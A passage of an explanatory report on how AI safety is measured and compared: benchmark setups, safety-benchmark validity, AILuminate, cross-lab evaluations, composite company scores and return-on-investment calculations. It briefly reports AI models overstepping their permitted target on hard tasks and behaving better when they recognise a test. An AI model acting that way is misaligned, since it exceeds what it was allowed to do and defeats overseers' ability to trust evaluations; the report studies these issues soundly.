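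Scores within a single setup also vary with how much reasoning the testers allow. GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but varied much less with the provider adapter, from 96.7% to 99.9%.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% with that setup, and The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes the low score to the setup discarding the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping that reasoning and condensing old context. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

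A buyer can reasonably want to know how a product will perform with all its features, and a researcher comparing models can reasonably want everything else to be equal. ARC Prize now accepts both aims, and its testing policy is to report the two results separately and label the setup for each.

Safety testers could adopt the same practice by publishing one result for the bare model and another for the finished system. For tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, the result from the more favourable setup probably matters more, because a determined attacker will look for settings that get the most out of a model. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of a dangerous ability, a regulator who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would have badly underestimated the risk.

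### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A fair comparison is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and its *validity* is how well the score reflects what it is meant to measure. Safety benchmarks may mostly measure how capable a model is.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by combining models' results on ability benchmarks into a single "capabilities score" and comparing it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely related to general ability or to the amount of computing power used in training. The results varied by subject:

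- Benchmarks for truthfulness, alignment and resistance to fixed sets of attacks rose strongly with ability.
- Benchmarks for bias, for resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, and for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a fairly weak relationship with ability.
- On benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for the risk of helping to make weapons, more capable models tended to do worse.

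A benchmark can still be useful when its scores are strongly related to ability. A more capable model may really be more truthful, and its users benefit whatever the cause. But the score is a poor measure of what the company's safety work achieved, since it would probably have risen anyway as the company trained larger models. The study's title refers to this risk of presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

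A company can partly allow for this by comparing its model with others of similar ability. Suppose models about as capable as Cedar's newest one average 80 on a truthfulness benchmark, and Cedar's scores 84 (invented figures). The four extra points are a better estimate of the effect of Cedar's own choices than the 20-point rise since its previous model. They still don't prove that safety work was the cause, because Cedar may also have used better data.

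The 2024 results are out of date on particular benchmarks, since the models are several generations old and the relationships may have changed. The underlying problem remains, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, illustrates it. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true. But Astra is also much more capable, so it may have found fewer of the tasks difficult and had less reason to overstep. Separate results for the impossible tasks would help to settle this. OpenAI also says that Sol ran "without production safeguards" but doesn't say in the same comparison whether Astra did, so readers have to guess whether the two setups matched.

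*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) covers a wider range of problems. It lists ways benchmarks can mislead the people who rely on them, and scores benchmarks on how well they guard against these failures. The project grew out of a list of problems that the developers of one safety benchmark had found in their own work and that could have given users a false sense of safety. It concerns the reliability of benchmarks in general, so it doesn't update the 2024 figures on ability.

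Chan and colleagues raised the problem of models that behave better because they recognise a test. A larger sample or a more accurate grader would not reveal this problem.

### Shared benchmarks

If every company used the same benchmark, most of the differences in prompts, definitions, attempts and graders would disappear. The best-known attempt at a shared safety benchmark is AILuminate, from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs shared tests of AI. Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025) introduced version 1.0 in *AILuminate*, with many co-authors from companies, universities and public bodies.

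AILuminate tests how a chatbot responds to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. AI graders decide which responses break the benchmark's rules, and each product gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. When MLCommons published the first grades in December 2024, it listed bare models separately from complete systems. Two Claude 3.5 models received "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o received "Good".

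The middle grades depend on how often a product breaks the rules compared with a set of reference models. A buyer can use them to see whether a product is better or worse than usual, but can't tell from a grade of "Good" how often the product will give a harmful answer. Two products with the same grade can have quite different rates.

Each test in version 1.0 is also limited to a single prompt and response, so the results don't cover attackers who keep trying over a long conversation or AI agents that use tools. The graders make mistakes, and even when all products share a grader, it can be less accurate for some than for others.

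Shared benchmarks also have to change as people find problems with them. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked to correct the flaws in AILuminate's predecessor, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* records that in the following months people identified many more ways it could fail. Each correction improves the benchmark but makes new results harder to compare with old ones. A company that wants to show a trend should run its old and new products on the same version of the benchmark.

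### Reporting standards

Companies that prefer their own tests can still describe them well enough for readers to judge whether a comparison is fair. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors started from an earlier checklist, added shortcomings they had noticed in companies' reports, and revised the result after outside reviewers commented. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest.

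STREAM grades report quality, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a dangerous model. It also covers only one area of risk, though much of the information it is meant to elicit would be just as useful for attack success rates. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports that leading AI developers published in spring 2025. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison can show where reporting fell short but not whether the standard has improved it.

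In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. It wrote that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". Princeton researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings from their work on how reliably AI agents perform.

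Guidance on benchmarks may not help much with attack success rates. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which Singapore's AI safety institute published in July 2026, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, even when it is automated. It also excludes the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents. Companies that want rules on how to count attempts or report a grader's errors would need another source, and the recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues are a good place to start.

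A second NIST draft, from August 2026, could make comparisons harder. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. ANSI (2026), the US standards body, contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital would probably learn more from a test built around its own patients than from a general benchmark, but nobody could compare the result with another hospital's. An organisation with enough money could run both kinds of test.

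In the meantime, a company can make its own figures much more useful with a few sentences. Alder could write:

> In October, we sent each of the 500 prompts in our published privacy test once to version 4.2 of the assistant, with its filters on. In 21 cases (4.2%, 95% interval 2.8% to 6.3%), the assistant revealed another customer's data. Two people checked every response that the automatic grader flagged and 100 that it passed.

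This invented statement covers all five features in the table at the start of the section. Birch could repeat the test on its own product, provided Alder has also published how it defines "another customer's data".

### Laboratories testing each other's models

Competitors can also get comparable results by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 with some of their internal safety tests, and in August both published the results under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also reported results for its own models on the same tests.

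Some of the results were unflattering to the company that published them. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on many of its tests, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attacks.

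One of OpenAI's tests shows why a single rate can mislead. On questions designed to make models state false facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models would rank higher if only errors were counted, but OpenAI's could rank higher on correct answers. Which is safer depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and that differs between a medical chatbot and a trivia game.

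The exercise had several limits. The companies relaxed some of the protections around their models to make testing possible, so the results apply to the models rather than to the products customers use. Each company chose its own tests, probably with the weaknesses of its own models in mind. The results were also dated by the time the reports came out, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

The companies cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 roughly tripled when OpenAI's staff chose the settings, and a rival testing the model might not have known which ones to change.

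## Combining indicators into scores and rankings

A *composite score* is one number made by weighting and adding several indicators. It lets a journalist or investor rank a dozen companies on one page. But whoever builds the score has to make many choices, and some of them can change which company comes first.

### How to build a composite score

A scorer compares two invented firms, X and Y, on governance and testing. For governance, the scorer looks for ten practices, such as giving a named executive the power to stop a release, and finds evidence of eight at X and five at Y. For testing, the scorer uses the attack success rate on a shared test, which is 12% for X's product and 7% for Y's.

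The scorer can't simply add these figures, because they have different units, and a high number is good for governance but bad for testing. *Normalising* puts them on a common scale. Eight practices out of ten become a score of 80, and five become 50. For the attack success rate, the scorer has to decide which rate earns 100 points and which earns none. If those are 0% and 20%, the formula is

score = 100 × (20 − rate) ÷ 20

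so X gets 40 and Y gets 65. The scorer then chooses weights and adds:

| Firm | Governance | Testing | Total, equal weights | Total, 40% governance and 60% testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| Y | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 |

X scores higher with equal weights, and Y scores higher with the other set. They tie when governance has a weight of about 45%. Equal weights are also a judgement, because they treat a point for governance as worth the same as a point for testing.

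The ends of the scale can matter as much as the weights, so checking only the published weights is not enough. If the scale gave no points at an attack success rate of 50% instead of 20%, X would score 76 for testing and Y would score 86. X would outscore Y with either set of weights, by 78 to 68 or 77.6 to 71.6.

Much of the evidence about governance consists of documents, which scorers have to turn into numbers. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which scores countries, gives more points for binding rules than for non-binding ones, and more for full coverage of a subject than for partial coverage. Thirty-seven of its indicators fall into five equally weighted groups. The remaining indicator, on AI systems with unacceptable risks, works as a penalty on the country's final score.

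Adding scores lets a good result in one area make up for a bad one elsewhere, a weakness that a penalty partly corrects. X's committees earn it enough points to offset a product that attackers break 12% of the time. A buyer may not accept that trade, and a minimum score for each criterion would serve them better.

Missing answers cause more trouble. Suppose the scorer adds a third criterion, incident handling, and weights all three equally. X gets 45 for it, which makes its total 55. Y publishes nothing on the subject. Y's total is 38.3 if the scorer counts this as zero, 57.5 if the scorer leaves the criterion out for Y, and 55 if the scorer fills the gap with an industry average of 50. Y can therefore finish behind X, ahead of it or level with it, depending only on how the scorer treats the missing answer.

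Composite scores can include many estimated values. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten language models on seven indicators, and 13 of the 70 underlying values are estimates. The paper plays down its ranking because the composite mixes how models behave with what their developers disclose, not because of the estimates.

### Four scoring exercises

Published scores for AI companies cover four things: how open a company is, what it promises in its written plans, what it has done, and how safely its models behave in tests.

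*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores openness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses written plans. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores conduct, based on whether there is evidence that companies kept their promises to the US government. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, combines all three in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which it publishes twice a year.

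| Scorers | Object | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | What 13 companies disclose about their main models | 100 indicators | 14 to 95 out of 100, average 41 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies' safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' public record on eight commitments | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 13% to 83%, mean 53% |
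| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices | Seven experts grade six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators | 0.33 (F) to 2.66 (C+), where an A+ is 4.3 |

#### Openness

IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The indicators include training data sources, water use, the company's organisation chart and risk tests. A high score means that a company explains a lot about its model, whether or not the model is safe.

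Rankings by transparency and by measured safety can be opposed. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers that let anyone download their models scored higher overall than the eight that don't. But such open models did worst in a new tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, according to Whitehead (2026) in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The two exercises may cover different companies, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to use a transparency score to choose a safe product.

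The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered the information themselves for six companies instead of relying on the companies' own reports. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score both years on the same indicators.

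#### Written plans

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, judged only the text of each safety framework. They scored each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, depending on how fully the text addressed it. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones. They then gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

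They describe two limits of this approach. A company could get credit for setting danger thresholds even if it set them too high to be useful. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share test results.

Scores for documents also go out of date. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute has since urged Anthropic to reverse the new version's weaker commitments on pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest: SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

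#### Conduct

Wang and colleagues used only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, so the scores reflect how the companies describe their own conduct. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four.

Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. But about half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 answers until they agreed, but their consensus doesn't show that another team would have reached the same scores.

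Companies can do well on conduct and poorly on openness, or the reverse. OpenAI came first here but was second from last among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions. IBM scored 95 for transparency but only 53% here.

#### A mixture that includes measured safety

None of the four exercises is based mainly on how models behave in tests. The Future of Life Institute's comes closest, with four groups of safety benchmarks among its 37 indicators. The other indicators cover areas such as whistleblowing policies, safety research, military work and whether the company filed a HAIP report. The experts grade each area from A+ to F and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the six area grades.

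Five of the nine companies returned the institute's survey, and they took the top five places. This may be partly because responsible companies are more willing to answer surveys, but the survey also gave the experts more evidence to credit, and returning it is one of the 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition of the index for which it did not return the survey. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much of that fall reflects worse practices.

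Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI scored 2.31, just enough for a C+. In the July 2026 edition it scored 2.28 and dropped to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed the same. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and a new expert joined the panel, which could easily explain a change of 0.03.

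### Why scorers disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They note that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by one researcher, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. In the July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch (2025), Google DeepMind has 21% and Meta still has 5%.

AI Lab Watch publishes its category scores and weights, so a reader can work out where the gap in that version comes from:

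| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing AI from scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
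| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 5% | 16.4 |

Google DeepMind leads in every category, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead. With equal weights, Google DeepMind would score about 20% and Meta about 4%, so almost none of the 16-point gap comes from the choice of weights.

Most of the difference probably comes from measuring different things. The 3.9 points for safety research have no counterpart in the framework assessment, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately ignored research papers and model cards. Both assessments cover risk assessment, which contributes 7.6 points, but AI Lab Watch gives credit for tests a company has run, while Stelling and colleagues give credit for commitments in its framework. Meta's framework earned points for describing specific ways a catastrophe could happen, and Google DeepMind's lost points for vague wording. Meta could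 therefore have a slightly better framework while Google DeepMind does much more safety work.

The two sets of criteria don't match one to one, so the disagreement can't be divided exactly. Some of it may also come from two scorers judging the same evidence differently.

Weights matter in the framework assessment, where the companies are close. Meta scores higher on risk identification, risk analysis and governance, but Google DeepMind scores 27% on risk treatment against Meta's 20%. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other areas for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. It moves ahead once risk treatment counts for more than about a third of the total, if the other areas' weights stay equal.

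### What research on ESG ratings adds

Investors have had this problem for years with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which agencies sell as a guide to how responsibly companies behave. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from the largest agencies have correlations above 0.9.

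Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- *Scope* accounted for 38%. One agency may include lobbying in its rating while another leaves it out.
- *Measurement* accounted for 56%. Two agencies may both rate how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- *Weight* accounted for only 6%.

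They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. Experts who grade AI companies they already have opinions about could do the same.

Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Disagreement also grew after governments made disclosure compulsory. Agencies disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure seemed to widen the disagreement more for outcomes. This is probably because agencies had no shared view of what good performance looks like, so extra information gave them more to interpret differently.

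This could easily happen with AI. Suppose two scorers both give Alder a zero for not disclosing its rate of serious incidents. If Alder then publishes the rate, one might give it a low score for having incidents and the other a high score for finding and reporting them. Publishing more numbers could be expected to bring scores closer together only if companies and scorers first agreed on how to count and what a good figure is.

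ESG raters and AI safety scorers also both use one broad word, "sustainable" or "safe", for many different things, and depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Berg and colleagues' finding that weights matter little also fits the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in AI Lab Watch's scores, though differences in scope seem unusually important there because the two scorers set out to judge different things.

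AI scores differ from ESG ratings in three ways that weaken the comparison. First, outsiders can test many AI models directly, whereas few investors can inspect a company's factories, so a shared test could remove much of the disagreement about measurement. Second, AI scores cover far fewer companies, too few for statistics like Berg's. The correlation between the scores from Stelling and colleagues and those from AI Lab Watch is about 0.76, but they have only six companies in common, so the figure is compatible with anything from no relationship to almost perfect agreement. Third, AI companies change their models and policies so often that two different scores given a few months apart may both have been right at the time.

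### Critics and replies

The most detailed criticism of the transparency index came from EleutherAI, a research group that builds openly released models, after the first edition in 2023. EleutherAI argued that many questions applied only to companies selling a service. BLOOM-Z, a model from an open research project, lost points for not reporting how many people it affected and for lacking policies on user data, although nobody was collecting any. EleutherAI counted over ten questions that didn't apply, objected to other scores, and put BLOOM-Z's correct score at 85%. The highest score for any model in that edition was 54%. The critics had a stake in the result, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

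The index team replied that they would give points to a developer that said it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny everything someone might ask about. EleutherAI seems right on this narrow point, because a question that doesn't apply to a model shouldn't lower its score.

They also argued about what counts as transparency. EleutherAI complained that releasing a model's weights and training data, which it considers the most important steps, earned only three points out of 100. The authors answered that releasing the weights helped a developer earn points on six indicators. EleutherAI then pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six.

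Part of this dispute is about weighting. In the comments on AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, which introduced the first edition, a reader asked how the indicators were combined into a score. The authors answered that each of the 100 indicators had equal weight. Equal weighting makes the sum easy to check, but a subject with ten indicators counts ten times as much as a subject with one, however important each subject is.

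Developers objected as well. All ten in the first edition responded to their scores, and eight contested them. When a reader asked about the top score of only 54%, the authors called the low scores "somewhat depressing" but pointed out that at least one developer met each of 82 indicators, so improvement was possible. Stelling and colleagues argue similarly that a company whose safety framework copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This shows that each practice is feasible for at least one company, but not that a single company could easily adopt them all.

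In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), AI Lab Watch's creator wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", meaning his percentage scores, and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that more cautious designs would leave out. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. That question is hard to answer for most composite scores, which are easier to defend as a guide to where companies differ than as a measure of how safe each company is.

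Some HAIP participants objected to rankings that ignore differences between businesses, and Wang and colleagues partly agree. They recommend that governments tailor future commitments to a company's role, because a promise to protect model weights means little for a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

### What to ask of a score

The most important details to look for behind a combined score are each item's score, its weight and the reason for the score. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published item scores and weights for five companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's 30% for classifying risks, for example, is the equally weighted average of 50% for covering known risks and 10% for justifying the risks it left out. Stelling and colleagues also give a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores. The 2026 AI Safety Index includes the evidence its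 experts saw but not their individual grades or weights, so outsiders can't reproduce its results.

Detailed scores also help readers catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, but their results section gives 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero and three scored two points out of three. The other two scored above zero but below the leaders, so they must have scored one point each. The total is eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

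Next, readers should check whether a reasonable change of weights would alter the ranking. A scorer could publish each company's highest and lowest rank under several sets of weights. In the framework assessment, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, but some weights would reverse that order because OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks. Both companies scored higher in all four areas than Cohere, which came last with 8%, so they would rank above it under any weights. Scorers would often mislead readers less by grouping companies with similar scores than by giving exact ranks.

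Scorers should also separate "not disclosed" from "not done". A zero from Wang and colleagues can mean either that they found no relevant document or that the documents they found weren't convincing. They mostly gave full marks for audio and image watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models, which is the reverse of how EleutherAI complained that questions that don't apply were treated. For example, a company with 11 points out of 30, including four for watermarking questions that didn't apply to it, would score 37%. Without those four questions, it would score 7 out of 26, or 27%.

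A better system would use four answers: done, not done, not disclosed and not applicable. Here are two invented companies with 30 questions each:

| | Done | Not done | Not disclosed | Not applicable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 54% to 89% |
| Company Q | 15 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 54% |

The lower figure counts undisclosed practices as not done, and the higher one counts them as done. Of the 28 practices that apply to P, it follows at least 15 and at most 25. A scorer who needs a single figure should probably use the lower one, since otherwise companies could gain by hiding bad answers. But a buyer who sees the full row can ask P about the ten undisclosed practices before signing a contract.

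## Calculating the return on safety and governance spending

Companies usually calculate the *return on investment* (ROI) to judge whether their safety work was worth the money, which scores and rankings don't show. ROI is the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost, over a stated period. If Alder spends $1 million on a safeguard that produces $1.5 million in benefits within three years, the return is 50%. The difficult part is estimating what would have happened without the safeguard.

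### The procedure

Alder's finance director can work out whether the company's $3 million filters were worthwhile in seven steps. All the figures are invented.

1. Define the spending. The filters cost $3 million to build and $0.3 million a year to run, and Alder expects to use them for three years.
2. State what would happen without it. Alder would have about 40 incidents a year from successful attacks.
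3. List the benefits. Alder will have fewer incidents, and its support staff will spend less time on complaints, which saves $0.2 million a year.
4. Estimate the change in expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size and added up. With the filters, Alder expects 10 incidents a year. If an incident costs $60,000 on average, the expected loss falls from $2.4 million a year to $0.6 million, a saving of $1.8 million.
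5. Discount later amounts, because money next year is worth less than money now. At 10% a year, Alder divides the first year's figures by 1.1, the second year's by 1.21 and the third year's by 1.331. The avoided losses are then worth $4.48 million, the staff savings $0.50 million and the running costs $0.75 million.
6. Subtract the cost and divide by it. This leaves a net benefit of about $1.2 million on a total cost of $3.75 million, a return of 33%.
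7. Report a range. Alder is least sure of what an incident costs, so it repeats the calculation with a low and a high figure.

| | $30,000 per incident | $60,000 per incident | $100,000 per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided loss | $2.24 million | $4.48 million | $7.46 million |
| Staff savings | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| Cost | $3.75 million | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |
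| Net benefit | −$1.01 million | $1.23 million | $4.21 million |
| Return | −27% | 33% | 112% |

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because last year's incident count may differ from what this year's would have been without the filters. If Alder also switched to a new model that resists attacks better, incidents might have fallen from 40 to 28 without any filters. The filters would then prevent 18 incidents a year instead of 30, and the return in the middle column would drop from 33% to −15%.

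### Four kinds of benefit

Safety spending can avoid losses, protect or add revenue, make operations cheaper, or give the company options for later. Listing these benefits separately helps because some are easier to check than others.

Savings from cheaper operation are the easiest benefit to check, because they should appear in the accounts, whereas avoided losses never do. Revenue is harder to check, because customers rarely buy for a single reason. Companies should also count only the profit on a sale, not the whole price. If a hospital signs a $1 million contract because of Alder's low attack success rate, and serving the hospital costs $0.7 million, the benefit is $0.3 million.

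A *real option* is a small investment that lets a company make a better decision later. Suppose Alder is considering selling its assistant to hospitals. There is a 30% chance that the assistant is safe enough and Alder earns $2 million, and a 70% chance that it isn't and Alder loses $1 million. If Alder commits now, its expected loss is $0.1 million. If it first spends $0.3 million on clinical tests that will settle the question by next year, it can enter the market only if the assistant proves safe enough. The expected gain is then 30% of $2 million, which is $0.6 million, or about $0.55 million after discounting for the year's delay. Subtracting the cost of the tests leaves about $0.25 million.

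Companies can easily overstate the options a safety project creates, since almost any project "builds capabilities". A company should count an option only if it can name the later decision, roughly when it will make that decision, and what it would do differently. The same reasoning can support delaying spending. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes research that treats security spending as a real option and finds that companies with better information delay it less.

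### The Holistic Return on Ethics framework

The best-known formula written specifically for this kind of AI spending comes from Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*. The five researchers, two at the University of Notre Dame and three at IBM, call their method the Holistic Return on Ethics framework. It has three kinds of return:

- *Economic* returns are direct gains in revenue or capital, and savings such as avoided fines.
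- *Reputational* returns come from the trust of customers, staff, investors and governments, which may later bring in money.
- *Capability* returns are real options, such as skills and software that the company can use again.

In simplified notation, the formula is

ROI = (Σ *d*ⱼ(*E*ⱼ + *R*ⱼ + *C*ⱼ) − *I*) ÷ *I*

where *E*ⱼ, *R*ⱼ and *C*ⱼ are the economic, reputational and capability returns in year *j*, *d*ⱼ is the discount factor for that year, and *I* is everything the company invests, including any extra spending on capabilities.

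Bevilacqua and colleagues illustrate this calculation with an imaginary company with revenue of $100 million that is considering a $1 million platform for managing AI risks. They assume the platform prevents a fine of 6% of revenue, or $6 million, in the second year. They then add favourable media coverage worth $0.5 million and a $0.5 million saving in software testing that requires another $0.3 million of investment.

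| Returns included | Investment | Discounted return | Net benefit | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided fine | $1.0 million | $5.40 million | $4.40 million | 440% |
| Fine and media coverage | $1.0 million | $5.85 million | $4.85 million | 485% |
| Fine, media coverage and testing | $1.3 million | $6.30 million | $5.00 million | 385% |

Adding the testing capability lowers the company's return from 485% to 385% but increases its net benefit by $0.15 million. The return falls because the extra $0.3 million earns 50%, which is good but less than the rest of the spending earns. A board that chose the option with the highest percentage return would reject this profitable addition, so it needs to see the net benefit too.

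At a 10% cost of capital, Bevilacqua and colleagues discount benefits by multiplying by 0.9 for each year, while the standard method is to divide by 1.1. The difference is small over one year (the first return would be 445% under the standard method instead of 440%), but over ten years their method would undervalue a benefit by about 10%.

They call the example "oversimplified" and acknowledge that the framework is "not backed by data". The framework is useful as a list of benefits that a company might otherwise forget, but the 440% figure is not evidence that ethics spending pays. Some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *On the ROI of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Domin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), whose subtitle describes a move "from loss aversion to value generation". That change of emphasis could make returns easier to check, since a company can count new sales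 but not the fines it avoided.

### What the fine example assumes

The 440% figure depends on assuming that the company would certainly be fined without the platform and never fined with it. Neither assumption is realistic, because many companies that break a rule are never fined, and risk-management software can't guarantee that a company will follow the law.

A better calculation multiplies the fine by the change in its probability. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the platform cuts the chance of a $6 million fine next year from 10% to 4%. The expected saving is 6% of $6 million, or $0.36 million. Discounted at 10% for one year, that is worth about $0.33 million today, so the company loses about two-thirds of the $1 million it spent.

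| Chance of a fine without the platform | Chance with it | Benefit today | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $5.45 million | 445% |
| 50% | 20% | $1.64 million | 64% |
| 10% | 4% | $0.33 million | −67% |
| 2% | 1% | $0.05 million | −95% |

To break even, the platform has to cut the chance of a fine by about 18 percentage points. If the chance was only 10% to begin with, the platform would lose money on this benefit alone, even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

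Adding the media coverage and testing savings that Bevilacqua and colleagues assume raises the return on the whole $1.3 million to about −5%, using the 10% and 4% probabilities. If the platform reduced the chance of a fine by the same amount every year for four years and cost nothing to run, the avoided fines alone would give a return of 14%. So a company could honestly report a loss of 67% or a gain of 14% for the same platform, depending on whether it counted one year or four.

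IBM's *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator v0.8.5* puts the formula on a public web page. It prompts users for returns, costs and a discount factor, but not for the probability of each return. Users can multiply each return by its probability before entering it, but those who don't will get results that, like the 440%, aren't adjusted for probability.

### Fine ceilings in the AI Act

The $6 million also understates the maximum fine. The 6% comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which set the highest fine at €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, "whichever is higher", according to Taylor Wessing's *Fines under the AI Act a bottomless pit*. A company with revenue of $100 million would therefore have faced a maximum fine of €30 million.

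Chapter XII of the EU AI Act, as adopted, sets different figures. The maximum fines are €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower one. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* extended the lower figure to "small mid-caps", except for prohibited practices. A Council of the EU document describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

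A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face quite different ceilings depending on how many people it employs:
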